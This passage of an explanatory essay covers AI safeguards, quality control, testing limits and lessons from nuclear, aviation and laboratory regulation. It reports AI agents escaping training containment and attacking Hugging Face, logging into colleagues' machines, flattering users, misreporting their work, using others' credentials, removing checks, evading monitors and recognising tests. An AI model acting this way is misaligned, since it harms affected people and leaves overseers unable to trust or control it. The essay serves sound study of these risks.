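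The effect of bans is also hard to measure, because a banned offender who returns unnoticed leaves no record that the ban failed. Classifiers are easier to measure, since testers can attack them thousands of times and count the failures.

### Do the layers add up?

Developers use layers of safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection arranged so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm or alert staff. Sharma and colleagues compare their own layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering some of the holes in the others.

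How much layering helps depends on whether the layers miss the same requests. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of three layers misses 10 per cent of malicious requests. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the requests, or one in 1,000, will get past all three. If the same trick defeats every layer and accounts for everything they miss, 100 in 1,000 will get through. Someone who uses that trick every time will always succeed, even though the average success rate is only 10 per cent.

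Multiplying the three rates is reasonable for random faults. But an attacker looks for an approach that works against every layer at once, and each universal jailbreak AISI finds shows that one exists for the system it tested. The true figure for a well-built system probably lies between the two extremes, nearer the worse one when the attacker is skilled.

Developers can make the layers fail more independently by basing them on different information. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely when scoring jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, and that pairing the probe with a classifier gave better protection than pairing the two classifiers. Account review adds information that neither a probe nor a classifier has, such as what the customer asked last week. Filtering the training data may help even if a jailbreak gets past every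 other layer, because the model can't supply knowledge it lacks.

### Can a model judge a request without its context?

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences outside the model because a model usually can't tell what its answer is for. A malicious user can withhold the context or lie about it. A model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless to honest people, while one that helped with everything that could be innocent would also help criminals. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024), they compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They conclude that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model, and that improving the model alone is unlikely to ensure it.

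McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. By contrast, work on frontier models typically looks at properties that don't depend on the application, such as whether a model will produce instructions for a bomb.

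*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points but rejects their blanket conclusion that safety is not a model property. Some measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so developers have to choose case by case.

The argument from context seems right to me about hacking and fraud, where the same request may come from a defender or a thief. Better classifiers can't tell the two apart if their requests are identical, so the developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as the account's history or the identity checks that vetted programmes carry out. The argument is weaker for requests with few innocent uses, such as detailed help with producing a chemical weapon. A developer can refuse those without knowing who is asking, with little effect on honest customers. AISI also thinks that subjects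 with fewer harmless applications may be easier to safeguard.

Defenders of safeguards can also reply that a barrier with small drawbacks is worth having even if a determined person can get past it. Many would-be offenders probably lack the patience or skill to spend hours looking for a jailbreak. The drawbacks of the latest classifiers look small. Anthropic estimates that they add about 1 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, and they refuse about one ordinary request in 2,000.

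The claim that simple barriers stop most offenders is plausible but unproven, since nobody can count the people who gave up after a refusal. It is also less reassuring where one success could kill many people, because the few who persist may do most of the harm. For those cases, AISI claims only that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

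## What can quality control catch in a system that is trained, not written?

Safeguards against misuse have limited value if the model doesn't behave as its developer intended. Finding such faults is the job of quality control. A company that makes infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, writes down what a pump must do, checks the parts it buys, tests the finished pumps, approves every design change, and corrects the cause when a pump fails. If the pump's software delivers a double dose, an engineer can usually find the faulty line and rewrite it. A trained model has no such line, so its developer can only retrain it or put controls around it, and retraining may change behaviour unrelated to the fault.

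### From specification to correction

A model's specification is written in ordinary language. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes tests of whether the company's models follow the principles in its specification, the Model Spec. Ordinary language leaves room for interpretation. The pump's specification can state a dose to a hundredth of a millilitre, but nobody can list every exception to an instruction such as "send no messages". When a user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

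The inputs to training are the data and the rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, which call for both agents and people to review the data. The graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, should penalise attempts to cheat and should not see the model's chain of thought. If they see it, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, making the chain of thought a poorer guide to what the model is doing.

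OpenAI broke this last rule by accident. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* describes the company's May 2026 disclosure that the chain of thought had fed into the reward in some training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, so the fault had survived several releases. OpenAI saw no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. It fixed the rewards, extended its automatic search for such errors, and asked three outside organisations to review its analysis. OpenAI had a sound written policy but no reliable check that its training software followed it.

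Inspection has to begin much earlier for a model than for a medical pump, which can't hurt a patient while it is half-finished. A model with tools can attack another company while it is still being trained, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it goes to customers.

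Changes are also harder to control. A manufacturer that replaces one valve can test the valve without retesting most of the pump. In a model, the same weights produce all the behaviour, so a developer who retrains it to write better spreadsheets has to check whether it still refuses to help with poisons. OpenAI keeps fixed sets of tasks and runs them on each new model to see whether old faults have returned.

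OpenAI tests corrections by replaying past incidents with new safeguards in place. In one test, it rebuilt a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI classed the missed cases as low in severity. In one of these, the model found that a resource had disappeared, logged into its user's other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. The low rating seems partly due to that failure, and the same attempt might have succeeded in a company with looser permissions.

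If a developer uses a model to write training data or grade another model's answers, the model's faults may pass into its successors. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the September guidelines therefore ask developers to track all such uses, so that they can undo the effects if a model turns out to be misaligned.

### How much a clean test proves

If a model completes 3,000 randomly drawn tasks without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. A service used a million times a day could still fail about 1,000 times a day at that rate.

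If a model completes n trials without a failure, testers can rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million trials without a failure, and they would have to start again after every update. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulations of more than 54,000 programming tasks taken from its own staff's work. Even a perfect result would not have ruled out a failure rate of one in 18,000, or about 56 failures a day at a million daily uses.

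OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra still received flags for serious misbehaviour, though roughly half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of this size are better at comparing two models than at showing that either almost never fails.

The calculation holds only if the tasks are a random sample of the work the model will do, so it doesn't apply when an attacker searches for faults or when the model is given new kinds of work. A hospital that tests an agent on 3,000 appointment letters learns very little about how the agent will handle prescriptions.

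Developers can make tests more like real use by removing identifying details from stored conversations and having a new model continue them. For agents, OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' replies. This tests the new model on a broad sample of real tasks without letting it act on real systems. But the simulated replies can be inconsistent, and a capable model may notice this and conclude that the task is artificial.

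### When the model recognises the test

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that the share of test transcripts in which a model wrote that it was being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over one training run. They also found that a model was less likely to misbehave covertly when it believed it was being tested.

The effect on the arithmetic depends on how many tests the model recognises. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly in every test it recognises, so only the tests it doesn't recognise provide any information. The table shows what 3,000 clean runs would prove in that case.

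| Share of tests the model recognises | Runs that carry information | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20.6% | 2,382 | 0.13% | 1,260 |
| 90% | 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |

At the level reported in 2025, models' recognition of tests would hardly have mattered, even in the worst case. It becomes serious when a model recognises nearly every test, and adding more tests of the same kind then does little good. The figure of 20.6 per cent could be too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

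Evaluation awareness seems to be getting worse in newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the safety report for OpenAI's November 2026 models, which found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He adds that the older model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so, and expects future versions to be aware of them all the time unless OpenAI changes course. He is extrapolating from two models, but even a much smaller increase would make the worst case in the table more relevant.

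A model that recognises a test can also look less safe than it is. OpenAI studied "metagaming", in which a model reasons about what the people testing or grading it want. It found that models that did this a lot respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Part of the difference may come from what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that takes a warning for an obstacle in a puzzle may think the testers want to see it get past. This result doesn't contradict the 2025 study, which looked at covert misbehaviour rather than warnings. Together, they mean testers can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed margin to the failure rate, because the error can go either way.

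Models that did better in OpenAI's tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models even where they gave the wrong rate.

In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to measure how often models recognise tests and to set a level above which a model may not proceed. This is sensible, but if developers measure recognition by what a model writes, they could satisfy the rule by training it not to mention tests. More realistic tests would address the cause of recognition, though each generation of models is likely to spot flaws in them that the last one missed.

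### Faults in the tests

A test can give the wrong result even when the model does the task as set. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had used for years to compare models. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the whole set, so a flawless programmer could have scored as low as 84 per cent. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which makes a high score less informative.

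A bad check does fairly little harm if it only produces a misleading score, but it does more if a developer uses it as a reward in training. Training then rewards a model for fooling the check and gives it nothing for solving the problem properly, which makes the model more likely to cheat next time. A pump maker with a faulty gauge ships some bad pumps and scraps some good ones, but the gauge doesn't change how the next pump behaves. Impossible tasks also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

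### What developers caught, and when

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI explained the following month that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. Users complained publicly, and within days the company began to withdraw the update.

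A few people noticed the fault before release, but OpenAI corrected it only after the public reacted. The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had pushed the model towards answers that people like, and OpenAI then asked whether people liked the answers.

OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the July 2026 attack, which Hugging Face discovered first. At the time, OpenAI was concentrating its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every test or training run in which a model used tools. It afterwards paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards high-scoring behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under stricter requirements.

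The company also built a new monitoring system. Detectors check the model's internal activations at every step and pass suspicious cases to stronger models, which examine the original model's reasoning and actions. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical boundary is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

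OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it may make the system look better than it is, since the designers already knew about the attack when they built it.

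An escape in September was a fairer test. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment had failed again, but this time OpenAI noticed before an outsider did.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days while teams of agents attacked its containment. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access. Outsiders have confirmed only part of the repair. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research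 had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic found its own three break-ins by searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure, so its routine checks had missed them. On 31 August 2026 it reported that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Searching old records comes too late to protect the first victims, but it can catch a fault that nobody knew to look for at the time.

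GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of quality control catching faults before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's tests showed that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI scrapped the release. The company told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that it hoped to reuse the base model and repeat the later training. That would save the expense of repeating the early stage and replace only the part that had probably introduced the faults.

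The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. That fault is similar to one that had led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1, but OpenAI evidently found it tolerable. Without a limit fixed in advance for each kind of fault, outsiders can't tell whether the new model was much better than the rejected one or the company had become more eager to release a model.

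### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to make that kind of decision open to challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An earlier proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), applied the idea to development as well as release. It took "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case has to state the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the conclusion, so a critic can look for the step that fails.

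Apollo Research is examining four claims at OpenAI that show how such an argument fits together. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims, which can be paraphrased as support for the conclusion that OpenAI's models are not secretly working against their developer:

1. Training did not reward models for undermining their developer's safeguards.
2. Demanding tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
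3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The claims depend on each other. If OpenAI can't detect the reasoning, for example, clean records from internal use are much weaker evidence that no model has tried anything. A good safety case would make this dependence explicit, where a table of test scores could hide it, so readers would know to trust the records less if they lost confidence in detection.

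On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

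Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Agents' transcripts would go into storage that nobody can edit, which would help investigators and stop an agent from hiding what it had done. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out what a model does once staff or customers are using it. By November, OpenAI said it had made safety cases part of its own process.

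thezvi considers the guidelines much better than current practice, but he doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, since the next failure may not be on it. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if something stopped it. Counting attempts seems particularly useful because they are more common than successes, so a developer would learn sooner that something was wrong. Airlines study near-collisions for the same reason.

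Another difficulty is that the developer both writes and judges the case. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that people need to look beyond specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture. thezvi adds that determined people will always get round rules, so rules are of little use without a strong safety culture.

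Culture is hard for outsiders to inspect. A written argument at least gives them something to check, though no document can force people to be honest about their doubts.

Outside assessors could do some of that checking. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining the alignment tests themselves. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors the same access as employees, and three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed called the agreements a retreat from that promise. According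 to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That seems the most serious gap, since the accidental reward for chains of thought was a failure to follow those rules.

Competition also affects how strictly a developer applies its own rules. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed common standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models passed an agreed level of capability. It said its own pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it couldn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic had also delayed the early training of new models by six weeks, a decision it said was independent of any security incident.

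The standards would need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggested combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI published came from its internal code, so outsiders couldn't verify them. These problems would make a threshold of this kind hard to enforce.

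### Can inspection find a hidden aim?

A more basic objection to relying on tests is that a system with a hidden aim could behave well whenever it recognised an inspection and wait for a better opportunity. It would pass, and a safety case based on its behaviour would be wrong however carefully the developer had written it. Random faults don't pose this problem, because they don't become rarer when someone is looking for them.

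OpenAI's tests show that its models can sometimes evade monitoring. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, OpenAI's monitors failed to notice. The model could also sometimes evade them when told to carry out sabotage. Because the testers had asked for this behaviour, the results measure the model's ability to evade monitoring, not its inclination to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, so checks that rely on reading a model's reasoning are becoming less dependable.

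One approach is to look inside the model. The detectors in OpenAI's new monitoring system do a simple version of this by searching the model's internal activations for patterns associated with misbehaviour. OpenAI has also brought in Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, to help monitor and debug training runs.

The best-known test of whether such methods can expose a hidden aim is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the hidden aim, using methods that included analysing internal activations and searching the data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the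 model as a customer would, did not find it.

The experiment is good evidence that access matters, which is a reason to give outside assessors more than a login. It is weaker evidence that inspection would work on a real case, because the teams knew there was something to find and the researchers had planted the aim using documents that a search could turn up. An aim that arose by accident might leave no such documents. Detectors that look for known patterns have a similar limitation, because somebody first has to collect examples of the behaviour. If a developer also trained a model to avoid setting off the detectors, the model might learn to misbehave in ways they miss, just as it may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning.

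Another response is to automate the search. In August 2026 OpenAI said it expected models would soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. By December it was giving auditor agents large amounts of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. An auditor changes the task or its surroundings, observes what the model does, and adapts its next attempt. These agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI turns such discoveries into fixed tests for later models.

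An adaptive auditor is much better suited to finding a hidden aim than 3,000 random trials, because it searches for rare conditions, as an attacker would. But it is also a trained model, and if it comes from the same developer, and perhaps from much the same training, it may share the faults it is supposed to find. Wijk and colleagues had a similar concern when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of the July attack. Using auditors from different developers would help, though companies may be reluctant to give a competitor's model that much access.

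Nobody knows how many hidden aims these methods miss. Researchers can get a rough idea by planting aims in copies of a model and counting how many the auditors find without being told what to look for. Even if the auditors found all of 30 planted aims, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That figure would apply only to aims like the planted ones. The test would be most useful if researchers varied how they planted the aims and included some copies with none.

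## What do the rules for nuclear power, aviation and laboratories show about the rules for AI?

People who run reactors, airliners and germ laboratories have had to guard against accidents and attackers for decades. Their rules mostly treat these as separate problems, and some of their worst failures came when the attacker was a trusted person. AI developers face the same difficulty with a model that may have a hidden aim.

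### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators divide protection into safety, security and safeguards. Safety covers accidents, such as a cooling pump failure, and security covers sabotage and theft. Safeguards cover governments that might secretly divert material from their own power stations to make bombs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries keep their promises not to do this.

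The three can interfere with each other. A locked steel door that slows a saboteur also slows an engineer who has to reach a valve during a fire. World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* (2019) covers a forum where nuclear experts called safety and security distinct but interlinked.

An AI developer's quality control resembles nuclear safety, and its protection of model weights resembles nuclear security. AI law has no equivalent of nuclear safeguards. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and New York's new law on advanced models excludes lawful activity by the federal government. These laws therefore largely don't cover a state that builds an AI system to do harm, and neither does the usual definition of misuse.

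US law also sets out how a nuclear company must control quality. CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces the regulation, which dates from 1970, as amended in March 2026. It has 18 criteria, and according to NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, a web page of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), companies must apply them to all activities that affect safety-related equipment. Several would be useful in an AI company:

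- The company may hire contractors to do the work, but it stays responsible for the quality programme.
- People who check quality must have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety.
- Nobody may verify their own design or inspect their own work, though the checker may be a colleague.
- At specified hold points, work must stop until the company's representative agrees that it can continue.
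- If inspecting the finished item is impossible, the company must monitor how people make it.
- After a serious fault, the company must find the cause and prevent a repetition.
- People with no direct responsibility for an area must audit it at planned intervals.

Such audits should find faults like OpenAI's accidental use of the chain of thought in its training rewards, which broke the company's own rule.

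Paperwork of this kind is weaker against people who lie. In 2012 South Korea shut down two reactors after discovering that suppliers had forged the quality certificates for thousands of parts. The operator had been collecting the right kinds of documents, but the forged ones proved little about the parts. Appendix B partly guards against this by also calling for inspections, as appropriate, at the supplier's factory and of goods on delivery.

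Outside inspectors strengthen a company's own checks. The NRC typically stations two inspectors at each nuclear power plant and sends others throughout the year. One staff member told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems the plants had missed. But *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) describes an internal document that proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40 per cent while keeping the resident inspectors. A former head of the NRC compared this with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima meltdown, when companies' self-inspections overlooked safety problems.

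The written rules are changing too. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision that covers quality assurance, among other subjects, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC's chairman said the revision would remove rigid requirements and unnecessary caution. Anyone who wants to regulate AI "like nuclear power" therefore has to say which version of the nuclear rules they mean.

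### Laboratories and the anthrax letters

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. Biosafety means protecting people from the germs, with measures such as filters and sealed cabinets, and biosecurity means preventing anyone from stealing or misusing the germs. The two aims can conflict. For example, a sign warning cleaners not to open a freezer also shows a thief where to look.

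Anthrax has killed people through failures of both security and quality control. In 1979, spores leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk, reportedly because workers had not replaced a filter, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Secrecy about the weapons programme, itself a kind of security measure, kept doctors and residents from learning what had happened.

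In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial.

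If the FBI was right about Ivins, locks and fences were nearly useless against him, because he needed access to anthrax for his job. He even helped the FBI analyse the spores early in the investigation. Counting the laboratory's stock would not have helped much either, because a person can take a trace of bacteria and grow more elsewhere.

The scientific evidence is weaker than the FBI first suggested. Investigators found four unusual genetic variants in the posted spores and looked for them in about a thousand samples from laboratories. Only eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced those to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that this evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same variants might have arisen independently in another batch. The laboratories had also prepared the samples themselves,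 so a guilty scientist could have sent the wrong material.

The committee did not review the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory, so its doubts don't clear him. But they make the episode a less certain example of an insider attack. The spores were a strain used in laboratory research, which still suggests that the attacker had access to a laboratory, but not necessarily that it was Ivins.

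Since the attacks, the United States has required background checks on everyone with access to the most dangerous germs. It also funded many more laboratories to prepare for bioterrorism, which gave more people access. AI companies have a similar problem when they admit more people to their vetted programmes for defenders, since each new member may be the rare person whom vetting should have rejected.

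### The cockpit door

After hijackers took over four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators around the world required airlines to fit cockpit doors that could resist gunfire and forced entry. The pilots could lock and unlock the door from their seats. In case both pilots lost consciousness, designers added an emergency code that cabin crew could enter from outside, but a conscious pilot could block it.

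On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit at cruising altitude. According to BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the official French investigation, within half a minute the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He kept the door locked while people outside called on the intercom, knocked and finally struck it violently. The plane hit a mountain about ten minutes after the captain left, and all 150 people on board died.

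BEA found that the rules' designers had assumed that any security threat came from outside the cockpit. BEA wrote, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." The designers had planned for a pilot who fell ill but had not fully considered one who meant to crash.

The way aviation doctors calculate the risk of illness shows why this matters. Under a rule of thumb called the 1 per cent rule, a pilot may fly with another pilot if the chance of sudden incapacity is no more than 1 per cent a year. The reasoning goes like this:

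1. A chance of 1 per cent a year is about one in a million for each hour (0.01 ÷ 8,760).
2. Illness causes a crash only if it strikes at a critical moment, such as take-off or landing. These make up about a tenth of the flight.
3. Even then, the other pilot will fail to take over only about once in a hundred times.
4. The chance of a crash is therefore about 0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a billion for each hour.

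The co-pilot waited until the other pilot went to the toilet, so the second and third steps gave no protection. The calculation was reasonable for random faults, such as a heart attack, but it failed when a person could choose the moment. A model with a hidden aim would raise the same problem for a developer that relied on average failure rates.

Nobody had noticed that the co-pilot was dangerous. He had passed a medical examination every year, but he hid his later symptoms from the aviation doctors and kept flying. He probably feared losing his licence. His insurance would have made a single payment of about €60,000 but would not have replaced his income. The BEA therefore recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, support from other pilots, and less severe financial consequences for those who report they are unfit to fly.

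The investigators did not recommend changing the cockpit door. They considered fingerprint readers, keys for pilots to carry, and moving the door so that it enclosed a toilet. Each option would have made the cockpit less secure or added cost for little gain in security, and they judged an attack from the cabin to be the greater threat. FlightGlobal pointed out that a similar crash had killed 33 people in Namibia 16 months earlier.

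Other cases support their caution. In 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight had a mental breakdown and left the cockpit, and the locked door kept him out when he tried to return. The co-pilot told passengers over the loudspeaker to restrain him, and landed safely. Letting a pilot back into the cockpit does not always save the plane either. In 1999 the captain of an EgyptAir flight got back in and tried to pull the plane out of a dive, but the relief co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and 217 people died.

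Three days after the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. BEA, which investigated the crash, thought this could make suicide harder but not impossible, and noted that it also put another person within reach of the controls. It found 12 earlier cases since 1980 in which a crew member had caused or might have caused a crash on purpose, or had been mentally unfit in a way that affected safety. In those cases, 425 people died.

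A safeguard on an AI system can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Developers restrict who can change a model so that outsiders can't tamper with it, but the same restriction may protect a corrupt leader from employees who want to stop him. A separate switch that lets several people halt the system together would reduce that danger, though it would give attackers another target.

### Are accidents inevitable?

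*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, gives a pessimistic answer. Perrow had studied the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. He argued roughly as follows:

1. In a complex system, small faults can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and no operator can understand in time.
2. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, so there is little opportunity to stop a fault from spreading.
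3. Extra safety devices add more parts, and so more ways for faults to combine.
4. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its staff are.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict this. They spent time on American aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at a nuclear power plant, where serious failures were very rare. Staff trained constantly and treated small errors as warnings. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing if something looked wrong.

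Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied the American military's control of nuclear weapons, which had a good safety record, and found a series of near-disasters that had attracted little attention. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. An organisation may have a clean record because it is good at its work or because it has been lucky.

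Aviation's safety record supports the optimists. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a nearly 40-fold improvement. Airliners became more complex over the same period.

Nuclear power has far less experience to learn from. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years, and three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, destroyed reactor cores. That is roughly one accident every 6,700 reactor-years. At that rate, the 440 or so reactors now operating would have another about every 15 years. Three accidents are too few for a precise estimate, and the rate would be higher if it included smaller core accidents.

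Perrow called accidents "normal" because they follow from how a system is built, not because they happen often. Falling accident rates therefore don't refute him, which makes his theory hard to test, but they do show that people can greatly reduce a risk without removing it. Airlines reduced their risk by studying one crash after another, which is possible only when each crash leaves most of the world unharmed.

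The attack on Hugging Face fits both theories. Impossible tasks, persistent models and a shared software store combined in a way that OpenAI had not foreseen, much as Perrow would expect. But two weeks earlier, staff had noticed agents using the store as a message board and had seen no need to stop the test. Staff trained like a carrier crew to halt work at the first odd sign might have prevented the attack. OpenAI later moved closer to the carrier's practice with a rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can quickly show that a critical alert is false.

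### The European Union's rules

AI laws differ in who must follow them. The maker is the company that develops a model or system, the operator is the business that runs it for some purpose, and the user is the person who gives it requests. One company can be all three, as OpenAI is when its staff use its models.

The EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test them against attack, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office oversees these duties and can demand documents or evaluate a model itself. The duties cover both camps' worries, misuse and loss of control.

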